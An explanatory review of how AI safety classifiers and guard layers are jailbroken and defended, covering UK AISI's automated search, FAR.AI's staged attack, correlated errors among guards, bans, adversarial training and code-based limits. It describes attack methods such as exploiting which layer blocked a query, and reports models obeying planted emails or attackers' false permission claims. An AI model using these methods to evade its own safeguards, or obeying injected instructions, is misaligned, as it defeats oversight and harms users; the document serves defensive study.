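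Davies and colleagues averaged only over attempts that produced a reply, so a score of 68% does not mean that 68% of all attempts worked. The average falls when they include attempts that the guard blocked or the chatbot refused, but the difference matters little to an attacker who can try each question many times. AISI used different questions for each company, so the two columns do not compare the companies fairly.

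The search targeted only the guards. To stop the chatbots themselves from refusing, AISI added a simple jailbreak that people had already found. Davies and colleagues consider preventing refusals the easy part, since people routinely get past a model's safety training but struggle to get past a dedicated classifier.

The few hundred dollars covered only the queries, not the expertise. UK AISI's summary of the work, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, acknowledges that the method took months to develop. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI withheld parts of the method from publication. After watching experienced engineers try to rebuild it from the public paper, AISI became convinced that others would need to do substantial further research.

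AISI also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The search triggered many flags, and OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary account for this. An attacker who sent only 1,000 queries a day to avoid notice would need almost two years to send 660,000. AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. One example is banning an account after repeated flags.

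AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. Both reproduced it and developed countermeasures aimed at it.

### Which version did the attack beat?

Anthropic announced in January that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its new system. AISI announced a universal jailbreak in February, but it almost certainly attacked an earlier version, so the two statements are compatible.

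Davies and colleagues probably attacked a different system from the one with the probe. They identify their target by its date, 27 November 2025. The system with the probe began a month of "shadow deployment" on the same model on 1 December, processing real traffic without yet deciding what to block. After reproducing the attack, Anthropic also suggested that guards based on probes might resist it better than guards that read text, which would be hard to explain if the attack had just beaten a probe.

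The most likely target is the two-stage system without the probe. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system with "substantial effort and automated tools", which fits AISI's work. If so, the same guard received a similar number of queries from bounty participants (569,000) and AISI (660,000). The participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities, none of which produced fully detailed answers to every question, while the automated search found a universal jailbreak.

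Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers at UK AISI and US CAISI had already found a range of vulnerabilities in successive versions of the classifiers, before and after release.

A later test by Anthropic researchers suggests that the problem persisted after the November version. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AISI's attack against the deployed classifiers and collected 135 working strings from a single search. They then tried 25 harmful biology prompts on each of three Claude models and checked the results with the latest classifier in use, and between 92% and 100% got past it. One of the models was Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the test took place after Anthropic had learned of the attack.

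These are bypass rates, so the chatbot may still have refused some of the prompts. Zhu and colleagues describe the target as the deployed "exchange classifier", which does not make clear whether the probe was also running. The countermeasures could also work beyond individual exchanges, for example by banning accounts that run such searches, which this test would not measure. But the classifier that checked these exchanges could not stop the attack by itself.

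### Strong attackers and weak ones

One could conclude that automated search beats the best classifiers available, or that the classifiers stop the people Anthropic built them to stop, who have less skill, time and money than a government laboratory.

There is good evidence that someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet, or spends a week inventing one, will probably fail against the strongest deployed classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty participants and professional red-teamers, and the majority almost never got past the classifier. But the most successful attack after AISI's got past it 84% of the time on two of the three models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood all the ready-made combinations in FAR.AI's July 2026 test.

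This protection depends on skilled attackers keeping their results to themselves. Finding a jailbreak like AISI's takes a research team, but using one takes no skill, because the same string works on new questions. Blocking a leaked string would not help much if the same search had produced 134 others. Retraining the guard might disable them all, but an attacker who still had the software could then repeat the search.

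Building these attacks may also be starting to take less skill. Around the end of 2025, human researchers needed months to develop AISI's attack and weeks to reproduce it. Since then, the coding agent in *Claudini* has designed better attack algorithms than people had published, though it had much richer feedback than a flag. An agent could practise on an open guard before attacking a commercial one. Nobody has shown that an agent can rebuild AISI's attack without help, but if a defence relies on the attack being hard to program, that advantage will probably shrink.

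Complicated jailbreaks can also make a chatbot worse at its job, which gave defenders another reason for hope, since an attacker who gets past the guard may receive advice too poor to be of much use. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the older guards lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other.

Zhu and colleagues found that this penalty shrinks as models improve. Averaged over all the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on five biology benchmarks, while Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Under AISI's attack, Opus 4.6 lost 2%. Searching longer for strings that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not increase the penalty. The benchmarks used harmless multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, several jailbreaks caused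 an average loss of 40%. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the penalty when arguing that a model is safe.

Constitutional Classifiers greatly reduce the number of people who can get weapons advice from Claude, and they now add almost no expense or extra refusals. But they do not stop a capable team that can send hundreds of thousands of queries without losing its accounts. The main open question is whether the probe changes this, since the published human tests of the finished system did not include a search like AISI's.

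A guard also protects only the traffic that passes through it. In August 2026, an Anthropic risk report revealed that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anyone asking for weapons advice through that channel would not have had to evade the classifiers.

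## Does stacking several guards help?

An attacker who can beat one guard may still fail against several in a row. This is the idea behind defence in depth, also called the Swiss cheese model, because the holes in one slice rarely line up with the holes in the next. The hope rests on multiplication. If two guards each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, the share that gets past both is

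$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025 = 0.25\%$$

If each guard misses one attack in 20, adding a second would cut the misses to one in 400, and a third would cut them to one in 8,000. This arithmetic applies only where any one guard can block a message. It doesn't apply to Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, because the second stage never checks what the first lets through. It also assumes that the guards miss different attacks and that the attacker can't get past them one at a time, and both assumptions are often wrong.

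### Guards that miss the same attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two guards that read the same input. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their bypass rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

For two guards that each miss 5%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both guards miss |
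|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.43 | 2.3% |
| 1 (always the same misses) | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of attacks that get through. The correlation of 0.43 was measured between two language models in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), where several models judged proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The two models each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did.

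Yang also converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

where $P$ is the share that every layer misses and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. By this measure, the two judges were worth 1.3 layers, and all four judges in the main test were worth 1.8. Taking the second judge from a different company helped little.

One reason for such overlap is that developers often start from the same base model. Three of the four guard models that Nasr and colleagues broke are built on BERT, for example. To measure how much a shared base matters, Chang, Kuo and colleagues gave 150 small chat models the same safety training and tested them on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026). For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the prompts'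 success rates. It was 0.984 for two models with the same base, 0.811 for two whose bases came from separate training runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too.

These were chat models, and those with the same base differed only in the order of their safety-training examples. Two guards trained on different data would probably have less in common. But the result suggests that changing a guard's base model changes its mistakes more than training the same base on new data does.

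The 0.779 is still high, partly because some attacks are hard for any model to resist. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar effect when they attacked several safeguards separately. When they left out the strongest safeguard, the difficulty of getting a harmful answer to each request explained 71% of the correlation between the others.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes on ordinary tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that it could lead to correlated failures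 when AI systems oversee each other.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. None of these studies involved an attacker, who could deliberately look for mistakes the judges share. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks transfer more reliably between models with similar internal representations.

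### Learning which layer blocked an attempt

Suppose each of two layers lets through one attempt in 1,000, and the attacker can get past each layer by changing a different part of the message. If the system reveals which layer blocked an attempt, the attacker changes the first part until the first layer passes it, which takes about 1,000 attempts. The attacker then keeps that part and changes the second until the second layer passes it, which takes about another 1,000 attempts, for a total of about 2,000.

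If every refusal looks the same, the attacker can't tell when half of the problem is solved. Both parts have to be right in the same attempt, which happens once in

$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

tries. With three layers, the comparison is 3,000 against a billion. The name of the blocking layer serves as a crude score, and it helps the attacker for the same reason that a score helped in the example with 20 features.

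The figure of a million tries also depends on the layers making different mistakes. If half of the candidates that pass the first layer also pass the second, one candidate in 2,000 gets through both, and the attacker needs only about 2,000 tries, even without learning anything about the layers. Hiding which layer blocked an attempt therefore adds little protection when the guards are nearly identical. It also adds less if the attacker can practise on a similar system.

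### FAR.AI's staged attack

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from FAR.AI, UK AISI and Oxford, tested whether an attacker could get past real guards one at a time. The researchers built an open-source system in which one guard checked requests to the language model Qwen3-14B and another checked its replies. The output guard received only the reply, so an attack in the user's message could not act on both guards directly. Both guards were smaller than Qwen3-14B.

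The researchers compared several guards after setting each one's threshold so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests. Few services could tolerate that many false positives, so the test favoured the defence. Google's ShieldGemma did best among the purpose-built guards, but Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model given a short prompt with a few examples, did better. Google had made ShieldGemma by fine-tuning the same nine-billion-parameter model, so a good prompt worked better than specialised training in these tests.

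The main test used ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests that have no innocent purpose. An answer counted as a success only if an automated grader gave it top marks for being both specific and convincing. McKenzie and colleagues first tried three existing attacks that do not adapt to the guards. The strongest, which rewords each request up to 40 times, never succeeded against the Gemma 2 system.

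A staged attack, which works through the system one component at a time, succeeded on 71% of the same requests. The attacker couldn't see the guards' scores but could tell which component had stopped each attempt. The search took 507 hours on a high-end graphics processor and cost about $1,000, excluding the considerable cost of finding settings that worked. The 71% was the best result from four versions of the attack.

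The researchers then assumed that the attacker could not tell which component had blocked an attempt. They developed an attack on a substitute system with simpler guards based on Qwen3, then used it on the Gemma 2 system. It succeeded on 33% of requests and cost about $30 to develop. It needed only 40 attempts per request on the target, so the operator would have had fewer suspicious queries to notice.

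The 33% figure somewhat overstates what an outsider could do, because the researchers chose the best candidates by testing them on the target's individual guards. The transferred attack also would not have worked against an output guard that reads the reply as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. Still, an operator can't rely on secrecy alone if attacks developed on other systems can transfer this well.

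FAR.AI's summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), calls knowledge of the blocking layer "critical" to the 71% result. That is plausible given the arithmetic above, but the gap between 71% and 33% does not measure how much this knowledge helped, because the transferred attack was also developed on different guards and used far less computing power.

McKenzie and colleagues report that commercial systems also revealed which component blocked a query: Claude Opus 4's API disclosed it, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 from indirect signs. They found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking the components separately. UK AISI also dealt with the guards and the chatbots separately when it later attacked the two companies' systems.

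### Hiding the blocking layer

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look alike. For example, when a guard blocks a request, the main model can write the refusal, so that the user can't distinguish it from the model's own. Response times can also reveal which layer blocked a request, because one that fails at the first guard gets a faster answer. To prevent this, the system can run every request through all the layers even after one has flagged it, but the operator then pays to generate replies that nobody will see.

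Transferred attacks are harder to prevent. The researchers recommend against giving the public access to guards or closely related models, including through moderation services that anyone can query. They also suggest training guards on private data or starting from a base model that isn't public. This advice conflicts with the practice of publishing guards so that smaller developers can use them.

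Hiding the reason for a refusal also keeps honest users from learning how to fix a request that a guard wrongly flagged. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off for guards that check an agent's actions. An attacker who could read the refusals succeeded 30.3% of the time when the guard gave no explanation and 39.3% when it followed handwritten rules for explaining its decisions.

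The researchers then refined the guard's instructions by repeatedly testing them against an attacker that read every message. The new explanations referred to what the user had originally asked for, without stating a condition that the attacker could fake. With these explanations, the attack success rate was 31.1%, about the same as when the guard stayed silent, and the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more of its legitimate tasks under attack. A guard can therefore give explanations fairly safely in some cases, but its developer has to test them against someone trying to exploit them.

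### What extra layers are worth

A second guard helps whenever it blocks something the first one missed, even when their errors overlap. In Yang's test, adding the second judge halved the misses from 10.5% to 5.2%. If the two judges' errors had been independent, it would have cut them by about 90%.

The benefit is greatest against unskilled attackers. Copying the existing rewording attack would have failed against FAR.AI's system, whereas the staged attack required expertise and about $1,000 of computing. Layers also make an attack harder to build, because the parts of the attack can interfere with each other. The staged attack worked less well on the unguarded model than simple rewording did, since the material aimed at the guards sometimes made the answers less helpful. A better attack might reduce this interference, but each new layer adds another condition that the attack must meet.

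A second layer can also protect the system when another layer has a fault. For example, one request in Anthropic's first bounty trial benefited from a software error, but an input guard could have stopped it before the chatbot wrote anything.

These benefits can be much smaller than separate tests of each layer suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older chatbot with weak safety training, and used an automated search to attack the layers separately and together. An eight-billion-parameter guard model reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3% by itself. Most of the other six safeguards made almost no difference.

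Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model and attacked the six weaker safeguards as one system. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Based on the separate tests, the expected rate was 47%, so combining the safeguards gave less than half of the expected improvement. The researchers also tested four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

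Each layer can also add false positives. With all seven layers, the system refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, up from 8% for the chatbot alone. It refused some of these requests only when layers were combined.

### Layers that differ in kind

An extra layer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Yang combined a language-model judge with fixed rules that ordinary software checks against each action's text. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that deserved blocking and the judge missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Across all the judges, combining a judge with the rules was worth 1.8 to 2.1 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for combining two judges.

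Yang's data don't establish that the layers' errors were independent, and no attacker was adapting to the layers. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even if the rules make different mistakes from the other layer, they can still make too many. They missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set about cloud computing and related systems, which they had not been written to cover.

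A safeguard that uses a different kind of evidence can still fail. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, a probe on the chatbot's internal activations, blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of those that the search had optimised to get past it. Even the strong guard model's effectiveness depended on the type of attack. It let through 3% of attacks from the first search but 19% from a second, in which a language model rewrote the requests. The second search made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. It succeeded 22% of the time without any safeguards, so the guard provided little protection against it.

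A layer that blocks nothing can also go unnoticed, because another layer may refuse the requests it misses. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, compared a guard that reads only text with one that also reads images, using harmful requests sent as images. The system refused 91 of 100 requests with the text-only guard and all 100 with the other. The chatbot itself made all 91 refusals in the first case, because the text-only guard blocked nothing. The guard that could read images blocked 99 requests. Operators can find such gaps by recording which layer produced each refusal, as long as they keep that record from the attacker.

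## What slows an adaptive attacker down?

Adding a guard model gives an attacker one more set of mistakes to search for. Operators can also hinder the search by banning the accounts that run it, training their models on attacks that their own automated attackers find first, revealing less about each attempt, and enforcing some rules in ordinary code. These measures can help even though any guard will sometimes misjudge an input.

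### Banning the accounts that search

UK AISI's automated search sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers, and a search of that size is hard to hide. The latest published version of those classifiers refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so 10 million harmless exchanges would produce about 5,000 flags. If the classifiers flagged only a tenth of the search's queries, that would produce 66,000 flags, about 13 times as many.

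The contrast is just as clear for a single account. A customer who has 1,000 harmless exchanges can expect half a flag. If false positives fell at random, the chance of five or more would be

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{4} e^{-0.5}\,\frac{0.5^{\,i}}{i!}\approx 0.00017$$

or about one in 5,800. An attacker who triggers the guard half the time would have five flags after about ten queries. False positives don't fall at random, though. They probably cluster on people whose honest work resembles what the guard looks for, such as virologists, and an automatic ban after five flags would catch some of them. The content of the flagged messages can help to tell the two apart. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of prompts that the system has already refused, a strong sign that someone is revising a jailbreak.

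An attacker can get around bans by using many accounts. If every second query is flagged and an account is banned after five flags, a search of 660,000 queries would use up 66,000 accounts. If the operator allows 100 flags before a ban, so that it doesn't ban virologists who use the service, the number falls to 3,300. How well bans work therefore depends partly on how hard it is to open an account.

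The operator can also look for patterns across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a hacking task among many accounts, so that each part looks like routine programming. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. The paper's monitor first gives each request a suspicion score, as an ordinary monitor would. It then converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the list to group the request with similar ones from other users. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether they belong to one operation. About 99% of requests never reach this last step, so they take hardly any longer than before.

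Brown and colleagues hid their attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
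| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Looking across accounts helps, but the false-positive rates are far too high for a large service. At a rate of 1.5%, the monitor would refuse about 150,000 of 10 million harmless conversations, compared with 5,000 for Anthropic's classifiers. A real service also has many more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Hacking is a difficult case because much of it looks like legitimate security work. The monitor also ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a stronger model might do better.

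Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and groupings. They found weaknesses that delayed the detection of related requests, so the researchers redesigned the grouping. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack even after switching accounts. But Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts can still complete some tasks. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reached a similar conclusion about an earlier monitor of this kind.

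Providers can't count the queries an attacker sends to a private copy, such as the simulated vending machine OpenAI's attacker practised on. Keeping a guard's parameters secret helps only partly, because FAR.AI's transferred attack needed just 40 attempts per request on its target.

Bans also work poorly against prompt injection. A planted email reaches the agent through the victim's account, so a ban would punish the victim. To reach the attacker, the operator would have to trace the text to its sender or to the web page that carried it. Bans are more useful against an attacker who tests the injection on their own account.

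### Training on attacks before outsiders find them

A developer can search for attacks before outsiders do and train its model on the results. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for an agent that operates a web browser. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning, writes an injection, tries it in a simulator, and receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It revises the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outside users, so its attacking model gets more feedback than an outside attacker would.

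In one test, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and uses the record of the attack to improve monitors and other safeguards. In December 2025, OpenAI released a browser agent retrained this way to all its users.

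Training a model on attacks helps more when the attacks are varied. Suppose an agent has 20 separate weaknesses. Training on 5,000 attacks that all exploit one of them may leave the other 19 open, while 200 attacks spread over 15 weaknesses would help far more. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found this problem in two leading automated attackers. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, one attacker succeeded 69% of the time during its training and the other 33%. The researchers then retrained the model on each attacker's successful injections and tested it with three unfamiliar attacks. The strongest succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model retrained on the more successful attacker's injections, and 27.5% of the time against the model retrained on the other attacker's.

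The attackers kept rewording a few strategies that worked. Existing methods reward them for varied text, which they can produce without finding a new strategy. He et al. instead break successful attacks into reusable components and reward the attacker for successes that earlier components can't explain. Agents trained on the results failed in 0% to 10% of cases when attacks adapted to them over many attempts. He et al. ran these tests on their own defence, and developers' own tests of other prompt injection defences have been a poor guide to how well those defences work.

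OpenAI has published the best evidence that retraining can help a model resist attacks it was not trained on. It trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks from its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested the model on the stronger half. It also withheld some datasets and one domain, agentic coding, from training. GPT-5.6 came to resist more than half of the attacks in each withheld set, and 89% in the best case. One class of attack that had succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in OpenAI's summary. OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce the model's general capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

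But GPT-Red wrote the attacks for both the training and most of these tests, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that it missed. For example, Yin and colleagues' small attacking model beat GPT-5.6-Terra in 45% of cases after practising on easier models. Their scenarios differ from OpenAI's, but the result suggests the remaining weaknesses are far from rare. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

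Developers can retrain guards on successful attacks. OpenAI improved its monitors by testing them against universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found by hand and with automated attacks. Davies and colleagues report that after Anthropic reproduced UK AISI's search, it found early signs that training a classifier on the successful strings helps it detect new ones. The benefit lasts longest if repeating the search takes more resources than the retraining did.

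### Revealing less about each attempt

An adaptive attacker's advantage comes from feedback. OpenAI measured this advantage by comparing an attacking model's success when it made independent attempts with its success when it could read the results of earlier attempts and revise. With the same number of queries, revision led to more successes, and the gap grew as the number of queries increased. A defender would therefore like to limit every attacker to independent attempts.

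The easiest step is to hide the guard's score, and commercial services generally do this. Hiding the score makes bans more effective, because an attacker with less feedback has to send more queries and so collects more flags. It isn't enough to stop a search like UK AISI's, which used only flags as feedback.

Delay slows a search because each round depends on the results of the one before. A search that sends 800 queries in batches of eight has 100 rounds, so it would take more than three months if each result took a day to arrive. But a chatbot can't wait a day to reply, and the attacker learns from an immediate reply that the message passed. Operators can more easily delay a ban, which hides the queries that caused it but lets the search continue in the meantime. There is little published evidence on how long an operator should wait.

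Randomness makes each result less informative. Suppose a guard reverses its decision with probability $\varepsilon$. A candidate that would have passed a share $a$ of the attacker's tests now passes

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

Flipping each of a guard's verdicts with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the difference between any two candidates by $1-2\varepsilon$. The number of queries needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so the search takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many queries. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, that is only 1.6 times as many. The guard would also refuse about a tenth of harmless traffic, 200 times the rate of Anthropic's classifiers, and let through a tenth of the plainly harmful requests it would otherwise have blocked.

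Choosing at random between two good guards avoids most of this drawback. Davies and colleagues report a preliminary analysis by Anthropic, which suggests that switching at random between two similarly trained classifiers may improve robustness, even if the attack can beat either one alone. The attacker can no longer tell whether a result changed because of the latest edit or because the system switched guards.

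However, a string that fools only one of the two guards will pass half the time, so the attacker can just send it again. Running both guards on every message would block it, but would double the computation and produce more false positives. Davies and colleagues did not test their search on highly random guards. Results from image classifiers are discouraging, because the detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to beat relied on randomness, and a better attack still fooled it 98% of the time.

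### Rules in ordinary code

Some rules can be enforced without judging what a reply means. If a company wants to stop a chatbot from revealing a password, a few lines of code can search every reply for that password. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of output filter with other defences. The researchers work at the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

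One study put three secrets in a chatbot's hidden instructions: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An evolutionary search sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Each secret that appeared in a reply added 0.3 to a leak score, while the chatbot's assigned name and phrases copied from its instructions added less. The study ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations.

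| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Full leak by round 9 |
| Fixed patterns and a guard model that screen the input | Score of 0.9 or more in round 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Round 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Instructions ranked above the user's text | Round 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | Round 277 |
| All of the above defences together | Worst score 0.1 in 500 rounds |
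| Output filter alone | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All defences and the output filter | No leaks in 500 rounds |

Deep and colleagues ran each of the last two tests three times, for a total of 15,000 attacks without a leak. The input guard, by contrast, failed sooner than any other defence.

The filter's perfect record is less impressive than it looks. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the hidden instructions, and the scoring counted leaks by searching for the same text. Both would have missed a secret that the chatbot spelled out letter by letter or put into a code. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is a version of the grading problem that Rando and colleagues described.

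The study also concludes that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but this overstates its results. When all these defences ran together without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored above 0.1. A single leaked secret scores 0.3, so the scoring detected no leaked secrets.

The filter works because the secrets are short, fixed and known in advance. A chatbot can word weapon instructions in too many ways to list. Even for passwords, a simpler solution is to keep them out of the model's instructions and have a separate program use them on the model's behalf, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

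Code can also limit what an agent does. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers including Carlini and Tramèr proposed in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's invoice in the morning's email and forward it to the accountant. One model reads only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails and picks out the invoice, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients. Before every action, the software checks those labels against a set of rules.

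An email that tells the agent to send a confidential file to a stranger may fool the second model, but that model cannot add a step to the program. The model could still pick out the wrong invoice, in which case the labels limit where the program can send it.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using the CaMeL defense completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as much text. None of the injections that CaMeL aims to stop succeeded. CaMeL does not aim to stop injections that only distort what the agent tells the user, such as a misleading summary. Its designers also showed that some information can leak indirectly.

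Tasks in which outside text has to determine the action are harder still. If the user says "add any meeting requests to my calendar", a stranger's email is supposed to trigger an action. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but users who get many requests may stop reading them.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested CaMeL and similar systems mostly with fixed lists of attacks, the same way they tested the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke. A few developers have attacked their own systems, but nobody has run strong, independent adaptive tests across the whole group.

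Narisetty and colleagues ran an initial test of Progent, which uses ordinary code to check each of an agent's actions against rules about which tools it may use and how. A language model writes those rules and can loosen them during a task. The researchers wrote an attack aimed at the rule-writing model and tried it on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
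|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success rate, workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success rate, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| User's tasks completed, average | 45% | 27% | 26% |

Progent clearly helped against the static attack. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence, because the attack used a single handwritten template and no search. The template also seems to have made the agent less likely to obey the injection, so the attack's low success rate may have little to do with Progent. The office tasks don't test the defence, because the agent ignored those injections even without it. Progent also cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about two fifths and required roughly 15 times as many calls to a language model.

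Code that applies fixed rules should still slow an attacker down more than another guard model would, because a search can find text that changes a model's judgment but not the result of a fixed comparison. The attacker has to find an action that the rules allow, or influence whatever writes the rules and labels. How often that is possible depends on the rules, and strict rules also stop the agent from doing its job.

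### What attackers do in practice

Few criminals seem to need an automated search. The evidence comes from *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Talos, Cisco's threat-research group. AI coding tools log their users' prompts, and Talos collected logs that attackers had left on machines. The logs covered fraud, password theft, attacks that flood websites with traffic, and the hunt for software flaws.

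Talos found that attackers most often claimed to have permission, for example by saying that they owned the system, and the model complied without checking. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or similar techniques. Some attackers saved their claims in files that the model read at the start of every session, so they did not have to repeat them.

Some refusals held. One model wouldn't run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, although the same person got help with other attacks by claiming to own the target. Another model began to resist someone who controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, but only after it had built the basic attack software. A third refused to look for weaknesses in an app, so the attacker switched to a model without safety training, which did the work. Bans and guards on a commercial service can't prevent an attacker from switching to such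 a model.

These logs provide little evidence about how well the strongest guards work. They cover hacking and fraud, where honest security professionals make similar requests, rather than the weapons questions for which companies use their best classifiers. They also come only from people careless enough to leave them behind. More careful attackers may use better techniques, or may need them as little as these attackers did.

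The logs support the case for monitoring across conversations. Several attackers split their work among sessions so that no single request looked dangerous. One group used more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective, to break into organisations mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused.

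## Can any filter be perfect in theory?

The guards in these tests failed because of mistakes that better training might fix. But several theorems show that no amount of training can perfect an external filter, which is a guard that sees only the text going into and out of the model. The theorems rest on assumptions that many deployed systems don't meet, and they don't rule out very good guards.

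### A message the filter has no time to read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an input filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful prompt. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in an ordinary-looking prompt so that recovering the request takes a long computation, which the model has time to run but the filter doesn't.

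The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a device from 1996 that takes little time to make and a long time to solve. The maker multiplies two large primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$ and a number of steps $t$. The solution is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

A solver who knows only $n$, $r$ and $t$ has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times, keeping the remainder after division by $n$ each time. The maker knows the primes $p$ and $q$ and can first replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

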